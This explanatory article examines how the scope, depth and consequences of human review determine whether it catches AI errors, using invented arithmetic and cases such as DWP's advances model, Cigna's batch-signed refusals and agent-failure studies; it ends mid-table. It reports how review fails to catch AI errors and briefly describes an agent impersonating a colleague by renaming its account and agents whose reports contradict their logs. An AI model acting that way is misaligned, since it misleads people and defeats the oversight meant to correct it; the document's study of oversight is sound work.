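# How the design of human review of AI decisions determines whether it works: scope, depth and consequence

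## What human review of AI decisions is meant to do

In human review of an AI decision, a person examines one particular output of an AI system and has some power to change it. For example, a clerk may read an automated refusal of housing benefit before the letter goes out, or a radiologist may check the regions that software has marked on a scan. Public offices, banks, hospitals and employers all rely on reviewers, and in some fields the law requires them to. Some reviewers catch mistakes that would have left a family without its income, while others approve outputs without examining them enough to notice an error, which is known as rubber-stamping. Much of the difference comes from choices made by the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system to make or inform its decisions.

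### Review, oversight, monitoring and appeal

Review is one part of human oversight, the wider task of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce, to a sufficient degree, the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that somebody holds the role, with training for it and a place in the organisation. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harms less likely and less severe. The definition grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany.

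The same framework splits oversight into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist who corrects one AI-written report works in the real-time layer. A developer who tracks accuracy over many scans and eventually retrains the model works in the systemic layer, and a compliance officer who uses patient reports to force a retraining works in the compliance layer. Human review belongs almost entirely to the real-time layer, whereas the developer monitors a running system and may never open a patient's file.

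An appeal also involves a person looking at a particular decision, but it begins with a complaint. In a seminar talk included in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguishes approving AI outputs and monitoring a system from examining a result after somebody contests it. An appeal can only catch errors that the affected person recognises and dares to dispute. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that objections may be few only because people do not know the procedure or fear the consequences of using it. Routine review needs no complaint and can happen earlier. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, attaches most importance to the time before an output takes effect, when an operator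 can still prevent the harm.

### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop

Writers usually sort these roles by the person's position relative to a loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common version, in which a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person over the loop sets objectives and looks at aggregate performance. People who approve every decision start rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Those who watch the system become less vigilant over time, and those who see only aggregates learn late about harm to individuals.

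The definitions of "in the loop" and "on the loop" are not fully settled. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), which follows EU usage from 2019, adds a "human in command" with ultimate authority, describes the person in the loop as someone who gives real-time feedback, and reserves on-the-loop supervision for low-risk systems. By that definition, a person who never approves anything could still count as "in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the loop metaphor is harmful because it makes a system seem safe without specifying what the human does, much as greenwashing creates an appearance of environmental virtue.

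The line is clearer if we ask what would happen if the person did nothing. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call the person a gate if no decision could be issued without them, and a switch if the decision would be issued anyway unless they stopped or changed it. An official whose sign-off is compulsory is a gate, while one who has a set period to veto an automatic decision is a switch. When people at a gate fall behind, a visible queue forms, and they may be tempted to clear it by approving cases without reviewing them. When a person with a veto falls behind, decisions are issued without review. Baum and Laux add that someone who must click "approve" on every case but exercises no judgement is a gate but not an overseer.

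Laux had earlier drawn a similar distinction between degrees of oversight, as part of a case for building distrust of overseers into institutions. First-degree overseers can shape the initial decision, as a judge does when weighing a risk score before sentencing, or a content moderator does when deciding whether a post stays up. Second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, can only correct a decision afterwards. The difference matters to the person affected, because an appeal body that restores a benefit in March cannot undo the rent arrears of January. But a correction can still come before a decision takes effect. If an office holds the day's decisions overnight and releases them only after a check, the checker can act in time and is a switch in Baum and Laux's sense.

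### What review is for

Deployers and lawmakers usually want human review to reduce errors, ensure fair treatment of the people concerned, make somebody answerable for the outcome, and build public trust. A design can serve one of these aims while failing another.

Fairness is the clearest case. The EDPS describes a study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system without that design, and some saw none. The study found no tendency among participants to follow the fair recommendations over the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Such review may serve a lender's idea of a good decision without making treatment more equal. A conscientious reviewer who opens one file at a time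 can still miss discrimination against a group, because it may become visible only across many decisions. For this reason, a Dagstuhl working group on job matching, in the report by Langer and colleagues, separated aggregate risks from individual ones.

Human review can increase trust and make a system look accountable even when it fails to correct errors. People may be reassured that a person checks every case, whether or not that person catches anything, and a signature identifies someone to blame. Gaube and colleagues warn of this illusion of control, and of overseers becoming scapegoats for failures that began with designers or organisations.

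### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main aim of oversight and identify four things a person must have to achieve it.

- **Causal power** is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button confers none, and neither would an override field that the payment software ignores.
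- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the risk and an action that would reduce it. The knowledge need not be perfect.
- **Self-control** is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines it, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions** are a real wish to do the job properly, with due regard for everyone the decision touches. A racist in charge of a university's admissions system could meet the other conditions in full and use them to mark down applicants of colour.

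On this account, moral responsibility consists of causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. This is uncomfortable for deployers, because a clerk who has no time to read the file lacks epistemic access and so is not morally responsible for an error they miss, even if they signed the form.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how much of it a given setting needs. Their conditions describe an individual reviewer and do not show how many mistakes an office will correct in a day. Some arithmetic can help a manager estimate that number.

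### Scope, depth and consequence

Three design choices govern the arithmetic. Scope is the choice of which decisions people review, at what point, and which question the reviewer must answer. Depth is how much evidence, time and independent judgement go into one review. Consequence is what follows from a review for the decision, for the reviewer and for the AI system. Part of each choice has a simple numerical counterpart:

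share of AI errors corrected = s × d × c

Here s is the share of the AI's errors that reach a reviewer. The catch rate, d, is the share of those errors that the reviewer notices, and c is the share of the noticed errors that somebody corrects in time. The formula holds by definition, because each factor is a share of the errors counted by the one before it. It helps locate the stage at which errors go uncorrected.

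In an invented example, an AI system at a benefits office decides 1,000 applications a day and gets 20 of them wrong. Under a check-everything design, clerks review all 1,000, so s = 1. With little time for each, they notice 20% of the errors (d = 0.2) and get 90% of those changed before the decision takes effect (c = 0.9). Under a selective design, the office uses routing, a rule that decides which cases go to a person. The clerks receive fewer cases, which include 12 of the 20 errors (s = 0.6), and with more time for each case they notice 80% of those errors (d = 0.8). The value of c stays the same.

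| | Errors that reach a clerk | Errors the clerks notice | Errors changed in time | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 20 | 4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Selective | 12 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 11.4 |

Under the selective design, eight errors never reach a reviewer, yet reviewers still correct more than twice as many errors as under the other design. The numbers are made up, so they don't prove that narrow review is always better. They also rest on a demanding assumption that a routing rule can capture 60% of the errors in a much smaller set of cases.

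The table also leaves out the harm that reviewers do. An override is a reviewer's rejection or change of the AI's output, and a wrong override replaces a correct output with an incorrect one. Wrong overrides must be subtracted from the number of errors corrected, and even a low rate of them matters because correct outputs outnumber errors by 49 to 1. If the clerks who check everything wrongly override one in every hundred correct outputs, they add 9.8 new errors a day and correct 3.6, so the office would do better with no review. If the selective pile holds 300 applications, 288 of them correct, the same rate adds 2.9 errors and leaves a net gain of about 5.8. Gaube and colleagues likewise treat monitoring as signal detection, the problem of telling a real signal from noise. In such problems, a greater readiness to act normally brings more false alarms as well as more hits.

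A deployer also can't assume that changing one factor will leave the others unchanged. Fifty hours of staff time a day allow three minutes for each of 1,000 applications, or ten minutes for each of 300, so a higher s tends to mean a lower d. A low c can also lower d, because clerks who learn that their corrections never take effect have little reason to look carefully. A better AI can lower d too. Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong, is especially likely with a reliable system, because people reasonably turn their attention elsewhere.

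The formula also counts every error equally, so it gives the same weight to a small overpayment as to the wrongful refusal of somebody's only income. The design of a review should not weigh them the same.

### Why a low override rate proves little

An office cannot work out d from its own records, because errors that nobody notices are not recorded. It can easily count the override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change, whether rightly or wrongly. Leaving wrong overrides aside, the check-everything office has an override rate of 0.36%. A neighbouring office might have a much better AI, wrong on only 4 applications in 1,000, and clerks who notice all four errors. If c is again 0.9, these clerks also change 3.6 outputs in 1,000. Both offices then report the same override rate, although the first lets through 16.4 errors a day and the second 0.4.

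In Poland, for example, public job centres used a profiling algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Staff had the authority to change the result. According to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the government's plan to scrap the system, they overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases, mainly because they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also because they feared repercussions from their supervisors. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The low override rate therefore does not show that 99 in 100 profiles were right.

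High correction rates are also hard to interpret, because reviewers may be correcting a bad system or making a good one worse. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* therefore recommends reading correction rates together with a qualitative review of actual cases. If corrections are frequent and warranted, the problem arises before decisions reach the reviewers. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats a frequent need for intervention as a sign of flawed design, and advises against putting such a system into production until its developers have dealt with the risks.

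An override rate becomes informative when there is something to compare it with. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI in software work, proposes comparing it with the machine's measured error rate and with the reviewers' catch rate on seeded faults. It argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing at all. A seeded test places a case with a known error among the real ones to see whether the reviewer notices it. If the benefits office slipped fifty such cases into a month's files and its clerks noticed ten, it could estimate d at about 0.2, which it could not do by counting overrides.

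## Scope: which decisions reach a person

Reviewers can only catch errors in cases they see, so scope sets the factor s, the share of the AI's errors that reach a reviewer. Most arguments about scope concern which cases people should see. A deployer also decides, sometimes without realizing it, at what stage people see them, whether they see approvals as well as refusals, and what question they must answer about each case.

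### Stage, direction and question

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes oversight at design time, at run time and at later inspection. Run time can be long, because many AI systems now act as agents, taking a series of steps on their own before they deliver anything. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs to their origin. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before a visible symptom was 67% of the run. They also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", asked somebody else and spent its last 81 turns waiting for a reply. A reviewer who checked only the end result would see that the task was not done but might never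 learn that the agent had renamed its account.

A review can also come too late when AI prepares the evidence for a decision that a person makes. Yorke points out in *Beyond accuracy* (2026) that an AI summary or classification shapes what officials know before anyone makes a decision. A clerk who checks the final decision against an AI-written summary of the file does not check whether the summary is accurate.

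Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays advances to people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment, and a machine-learning model scores the requests for risk of fraud. DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, states that an employee decides each request the model flags as high-risk, but it also mentions requests that go through automatically. The record's claim that humans make all payment decisions can therefore be true only of the requests that somebody sees.

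This is one-sided review, which protects an honest claimant from refusal by a machine but may let a fraudulent request that the model passes go unreviewed. Mistaken approvals can also hurt claimants, as DWP's record shows, because an overpayment becomes a debt that the department recovers from the claimant. Many deployers would still find it natural to review only refusals, on the assumption that a mistaken approval hurts nobody. If 14 of the 20 daily errors in the invented benefits office were wrongful refusals and the rest wrongful approvals, a refusals-only rule could never raise s above 0.7, however carefully the clerks read.

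DWP's staff do not see the risk rating, and nobody tells them that the model produced the referral, so they ask whether to pay the advance rather than whether the model's output is accurate. A third question is whether the system should decide the case at all. Suppose an applicant has fled a violent home and cannot produce a tenancy agreement. An AI refusal may be accurate under a rule that requires the document. Only a clerk with permission to ask the third question would take the case out of the automated process.

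Some wider questions about a model can't be answered from any single case file. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, found that the model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff were no more likely to refuse the requests it flagged. Some age groups were flagged more often but had fewer confirmed frauds. DWP chose to retrain the model and keep using it.

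### Every case, a random tenth or a risky tenth

The simplest routing rule sends every case to a person, so s = 1. DWP once came close to this for advances, requiring all Universal Credit claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid one. In the fairness assessment, DWP now rejects checking everyone because it would be inefficient for the department and add a step for every legitimate claimant. Even a rule that covers every decision can miss AI work that never appears as a decision, such as the summary of the file.

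If the clerks in the invented office instead review a random tenth of the day's 1,000 applications, they see on average two of the 20 errors. Under random selection, s equals the share of cases reviewed. A tenth chosen by a good risk score might contain 12 of the errors, which would raise s to 0.6 for the same number of files.

DWP reports that its model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random control group. A score that did as well at finding AI errors would put six of the 20 errors into a tenth of the files, half the 12 that the good score puts there. This suggests that 12 is ambitious, though the comparison is loose because DWP's model is designed to detect fraud by claimants, not mistakes by an AI.

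According to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, German law has allowed tax offices to run fully automated procedures since January 2017, with a risk management system that identifies cases an official must check by hand. Any risk score is weakest on errors that look like ordinary cases. The technical details of the German system are secret, which is a reasonable precaution against tax evasion but also prevents outsiders from working out which kinds of error it lets through.

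### Low confidence, and the errors it lets through

Many systems produce a score that deployers can read as confidence, and sending the low-confidence cases to people is easy to set up. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with an AI fact-checker that rated 1,918 AI-written sentences as accurate or inaccurate. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed with the majority as its confidence. When confidence was 0.62 or lower, they replaced the AI's verdict with the majority vote of several human raters.

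The rule sent 280 sentences to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the people on 71.3%, so overall accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. These percentages imply that the AI made about 236 errors in all, of which only about 111 were among the 280 sentences. The other 125 were in confident cases that no person saw. They made up about three fifths of the errors left at the end, and the human raters' own mistakes made up the rest.

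Confident errors do not reach a reviewer because this kind of score measures how consistently a model gives an answer. If the model misinterprets a rule or relies on an outdated fact, it may give the same wrong answer 50 times out of 50. Yorke's study shows a similar pattern across different set-ups of one model. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sorted 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics under eight set-ups, which varied features such as the examples in the prompt and the output format. The set-ups produced conflicting labels for 291 questions, which a deployer might sensibly send to people. For another 191, all eight produced the same label, but it differed from the human coders' label.

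UK guidance describes sending uncertain outputs to trained reviewers, so Yorke applied a hypothetical rule that flags any output with a score below 0.99. The score was the highest probability that the model gave to a valid topic code at one chosen point in its output. Under the default set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of outputs. The rest were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for all outputs, so roughly two thirds of the errors would have reached a reviewer.

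When the prompt asked the model to reason step by step, the same rule flagged 0.9% of outputs. Accuracy among the unflagged outputs was 68.7%, close to the 68.5% for all outputs, so nearly every error would have gone unreviewed. Across the eight set-ups, the flagged share ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, while accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%.

Part of the explanation is technical. When the model writes its reasoning before its answer, the score may be taken before the model reaches its final label, so it may not measure confidence in that label. An office could easily make the same mistake when improving a prompt, and almost no cases would then go to review even though accuracy had hardly changed. Yorke also analysed 37 UK and EU policy documents and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave many choices about measures and thresholds to individual organisations.

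The experiment involved no reviewers, so it measures which outputs would reach people but not how many errors they would have corrected. An "error" is a disagreement with human coders, whose labels are sometimes debatable. For example, one MP asked for help for women facing violence from their partners and described a refuge in financial crisis. The coders and five set-ups filed the question under law and crime, while the other three set-ups filed it under social welfare.

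### When people should leave confident cases alone

Letting an AI's confident errors through can still be the right policy if people would make more errors on the same cases. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a method for identifying such cases and tested it on fact-checking. Participants recruited online in the United States judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They had a link to a Google search and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at another $20. In the first round, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. The economists had calibrated these estimates, so about 70% of statements with an estimate of 0.7 were true.

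Let x be the AI's estimate of the probability that one of two possible answers is correct. An AI deciding alone picks the more likely answer, so it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger (90% when x = 0.9). Let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees the estimate answers correctly. To maximise accuracy, the designer compares these two probabilities at each value of x and assigns the case to the AI or the person, whichever is more likely to be right.

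V is a sufficient statistic. If people's accuracy depends only on the estimate they see, and not on the policy that sent them the case, then V and the distribution of the AI's estimates are enough to predict the accuracy of any such policy, without a theory of why people err. The measured curve for V was roughly convex, lower in the middle and rising towards both ends. With a curve of that shape, showing people a less precise estimate cannot improve accuracy, so people who receive a case should see the exact figure.

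When the AI was completely uncertain, at x = 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. Below 0.33 and above 0.69, people did worse than the AI would have alone. They could see its estimate and could have simply followed it, but they trusted their own information too much. The predicted best policy was to automate those confident cases and give people the rest, about 45% of the statements. In a second round, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five policies.

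| Who decides | What people see of the AI's estimate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Nothing | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | The exact estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Nothing | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The exact estimate | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%, so splitting the cases beat both full automation and having people decide everything. With the cases split, showing people the AI's estimates on their share added only 0.2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The predictions were mostly accurate, but people without AI help did up to two points better than V implied, probably because the statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people.

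Fewer decisions are worth sending to people when the AI is more accurate. In a 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues applied the same V curve to estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model with web search. The model alone was 86.4% accurate. The best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people and gain 0.4 percentage points over full automation, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-4o on the same sample. If people decided every statement after seeing the model's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These forecasts assume that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's.

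For tasks like this one, the result is good evidence against having people routinely decide cases where the AI is confident. It may not apply to a benefits office, where trained clerks might know things that are missing from the AI's data. The participants were amateurs who spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement, and the experiment counted every mistake equally.

### High stakes and irreversible decisions

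*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilisational risk, favours limiting what an AI can do without extra authorisation and directing reviewers' attention to decisions with greater potential impact. Reviewing those decisions may find no more errors than reviewing a random sample, but the errors it finds can be more harmful. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors across a day's 1,000 applicants, and reviewers check the 100 who have no other income. If the AI errs on them no more often than on anyone else, their files contain two errors, the same as a random 100 would on average. But if each of those two would cost a household £5,000, and each of the other 18 would cost £100, the two account for about 85% of the harm.

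Review rules should treat irreversible decisions separately. An office can correct a late benefit by paying the arrears, but it can't undo an eviction. In the study by Wang and colleagues, restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. If an agent can send payments or delete records, it makes sense for a person to review those steps just before they happen.

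Stakes routing misses harm that the file does not show, such as an eviction notice that the applicant never mentioned. It also misses small errors repeated across many cases. An underpayment of £3 a week would never cross a threshold for individual harm, but across 10,000 households it comes to £1.56 million a year.

### Appeals

Letting the people affected choose which decisions are reviewed makes use of facts that no score contains, but it leaves out any decision they don't appeal. American health insurers, for example, often require approval before they will pay for a treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers the private plans within Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals in 2024, and insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of the appealed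 refusals. The figures cover all refusals, whether or not an AI system was involved.

Out of every 1,000 refusals, 115 went to appeal and about 93 were overturned. Nobody reviewed the other 885. The 80.7% reversal rate can't be assumed to hold for them, because people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, and some reversals only reflect paperwork that arrived late. But if one in five of the 885 was wrong, 177 wrongful refusals stood, nearly twice as many as appeals corrected. Appeals also miss most mistaken approvals, because hardly anyone contests them.

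The reversal rate also depends on what happens after the appeal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in managed care under Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. Medicare Advantage is the only one of the three where a refusal that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer. A federal inspector's office has suggested that the prospect of independent review makes insurers look more carefully the first time.

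### Sampling the cases that nobody flagged

Suppose the benefits office handles 1,000 files a day and reviews only the 100 that its risk score selects, and the clerks find 12 errors. From those reviews alone, the office cannot tell whether the 1,000 files contain 20 errors or 200. To estimate the total, it also has to review a random sample of the 900 files that the score did not select. If clerks chose files that looked odd, they would again be selecting by apparent risk, and the error rate in those files would not be a reliable estimate of the rate in the rest.

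DWP does something similar. It mixes a random control group in with the high-risk referrals and does not tell clerks which cases are which, so they have no reason to skim the random ones. The claim that the model is three times better than random selection is based on comparing the two groups.

The sample also has to be large enough. DWP told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in a letter that its model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 flagged requests that staff refused. The department estimates all fraud and error on advances in 2024/25 at between £0 and £60 million, a range too wide to show from the savings whether the model catches most of the fraud or little of it. Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises committee papers, quotes the department as having no "formal random enquiry programme" for advances.

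A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the errors the rule misses. If the invented office samples 50 unflagged files a day, it will have 1,000 after 20 working days. At a rate of eight errors in every 900 unflagged files, the sample should contain about nine, but chance could make it as few as three or as many as 15. The office could therefore estimate anywhere from about 50 to 270 unflagged errors for the month, when the true figure is 160. A sample of 100 files with no errors is weak evidence, because it is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%. Clerks who notice only 80% of the errors in a sample will also make the rule look better than it is.

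### Should a person review everything?

There are arguments for universal review besides accuracy. One is that an office that takes away somebody's income owes them the attention of a person who could have decided otherwise, even if its decisions are good on average. Another is accountability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, which requires that a human understood the system's behaviour and could influence it before anyone can be held responsible. When a refusal is automatic, the nearest such person may be whoever chose a threshold months ago. Targeted review can also miss failures that nobody predicted, because every routing rule relies on a guess about what will go wrong. Yorke's near-empty review pile shows how badly that guess can fail without anyone noticing.

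Supporters of selective review can accept the first two aims but deny that reviewing every decision achieves them. A clerk who approves a file after three minutes has not given the applicant much attention, and may not understand the decision well enough to answer for it. Baum and Laux go further and define an overseer as someone who can intervene without taking part in every decision. Agarwal and colleagues found that, at least in their task, human decisions on the AI's confident cases made the results worse.

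Whether selective review finds more errors than checking everything depends on s × d, where s is the share of errors that reach a reviewer and d is the share of those the reviewer catches. In the earlier example, selective review finds 48% of all errors and checking everything finds 20%. If the risk score sent only 30% of errors to the clerks and they still caught 80% of those, selective review would find 24%, and its advantage would nearly disappear. So an office that hasn't measured how many errors its routing rule sends to review has no good basis for claiming that selective review is better.

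Universal review is better at finding rare, unexpected faults, even when the clerks are hurried. A fault that affects one application in 10,000 would occur once every ten working days. If the risk score never flags it, clerks who read everything and notice a fifth of errors would find it about once in 50 working days. The daily sample of 50 unflagged files, read with a catch rate of 80%, would find it about once in 225. These estimates assume that a strange error is as easy to notice as a familiar one, so both designs may perform worse in practice.

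Having a person review every decision is worthwhile only for refusals that would do serious or irreversible harm, and only if there are few enough for staff to read each file properly. For other decisions, staff will usually correct more errors per hour by reviewing the cases flagged by a tested risk score, along with a standing random sample. Where the law gives people a right to human review, the office must provide it even if its routing rule would not send the case to a person.

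## Depth: what the reviewer actually examines

Once a case reaches a reviewer, the chance of catching an error depends on the depth of the review. An outside observer can check four aspects of this depth: whether the reviewer has evidence beyond the AI's account of the case, how long they spend on the case, whether they form a view independently of the AI's answer, and whether they record their reasons.

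More of one does not make up for a lack of another. Suppose 12 errors reach the clerks in the invented benefits office, and five of those errors arose because an AI-written summary left out a document. Clerks who read only the summary can notice at most seven of the 12, so d can't rise above 0.58 even if they spend an hour on each case. Clerks who have the whole file but only three minutes may never reach the document that the summary left out.

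### Refusals signed in batches

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, used a form of review with almost no depth. Many states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna handled some of these refusals through a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". A program compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. If the claim did not match, the program marked it for refusal, and a company doctor signed the refusals in batches. The program was more than a decade old and much simpler than today's AI systems, but the doctors had the same job as people who review AI decisions, which was to approve or reject a machine's output.

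Cigna's internal records showed that its doctors refused over 300,000 claims in this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total, whereas three minutes per claim would have taken 15,000 hours. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals. Former employees also said the doctors saw no patient records, so more time would not have helped unless Cigna had also given them those records.

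One of the refusals went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test found the deficiency, but Cigna wrote that the test was "not medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer finally read the medical record and found that the test was justified.

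Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they affect who pays and do not prevent care. A former executive who helped create PXDX said it picked out claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. The records can't show how many refusals were wrong, because a doctor who signs without looking will approve correct and incorrect refusals alike.

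ProPublica later reported that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers had written to Cigna, arguing that high reversal rates elsewhere might mean PXDX was leaving policyholders to pay for care that their contracts covered. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reported that two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, had sued in a federal court in California. They argue that Cigna broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. Cigna responded to the suit by saying that it uses the technology to verify coding.

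### Evidence that the AI did not write

Cigna's doctors lacked the patient's file, whereas people who review the work of AI agents often have plenty of material. But much of what they read first is the agent's own report of what it did, which the full log can contradict. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A reviewer who read the log might have noticed the contradiction.

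The final answer can be even less informative. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, a content filter crashed the agent in charge, and the surrounding software issued an answer that no agent had produced. A reviewer who reads only such an answer may notice nothing odd.

Reading every log in full is not a simple fix, though. Wang and colleagues left out seven logs of more than 200,000 characters because nobody could read them in one pass, and a log of that length would take a person over two hours to read. They also studied only failed runs. Successful runs may also contain contradictory messages, and a reviewer who stopped at every contradiction would then raise many false alarms.

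For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who used coding agents at least weekly. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, watched it as it ran and reviewed the code afterwards. The interviewees found agent-written code hard to review, and one way they coped was to treat test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

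A test is better evidence that code works than the agent's assurance, because the test runs the code. But a test checks only what its author thought of, and if the agent also wrote the test, the same misunderstanding can appear in both the code and the test. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on patches that pass their tests and still do not work. If a developer relies on passing tests to review code, somebody still has to examine the tests.

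The interviews record what developers say they do, so they can't show how many faults developers miss. Twelve of the 17 interviewees also worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), a small study that looked at finished work, points in a similar direction. In it, 20 professionals thought aloud while using the same AI agent for a data-science hiring assessment. Participants who handed more work to the agent finished more of the assessment but were more likely to submit an invalid solution. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, and they finished less of the assessment as a result. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the weaker ones may have delegated more. Even so, an employer who counted only completed work would have ranked some of the careful reviewers below people whose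 solutions were invalid.

### Whether explanations deepen a review

Many systems provide an explanation with each output, such as a written rationale or a heatmap showing which part of a scan influenced the result. This explanation comes from the same AI that the reviewer is checking. It can give the reviewer something specific to check or just make the answer more convincing.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports Microsoft's trial of its own AI agent, which sorts suspicious emails reported by staff. Security analysts who used the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate by the trial's measure. The agent's explanations for its verdicts and its ranking of the emails both contributed significantly to the gain in efficiency.

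Efficiency is a good reason to provide explanations, but neither efficiency nor overall accuracy shows whether analysts catch more of the agent's mistakes. Suppose the AI in the benefits office gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the clerks review all 1,000 with or without explanations.

| | Correct outputs wrongly overridden | AI errors caught | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 2% of 980 (19.6) | 50% of 20 (10) | 29.6 |
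| With explanations | 0.5% of 980 (4.9) | 25% of 20 (5) | 19.9 |

In this invented example, explanations make the clerks more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it is right. The office ends the day with a third fewer errors, but the catch rate has halved and the total is only slightly below the 20 errors the AI would make alone. To find out whether explanations deepen review, an office has to compare catch rates on cases the AI got wrong.

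Research on whether explanations help reviewers is mixed. Dhanorkar and colleagues survey work in which counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer, improved joint decisions. In other work they cite, wording that expressed the AI's uncertainty reduced over-reliance, but readers can misinterpret explanations because of superficial features. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, cautions that a plausible heatmap may not reflect the model's actual reasoning and does not prevent over-reliance.

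What an explanation contains probably matters more than whether there is one. A clerk who reads "Refused because the March payslip is over the limit" knows to check the payslip, where a misread figure is easy to spot. "The applicant does not meet the income criteria" only restates the refusal.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer with good evidence and enough time can still start from the AI's answer and look for reasons to accept it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

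| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
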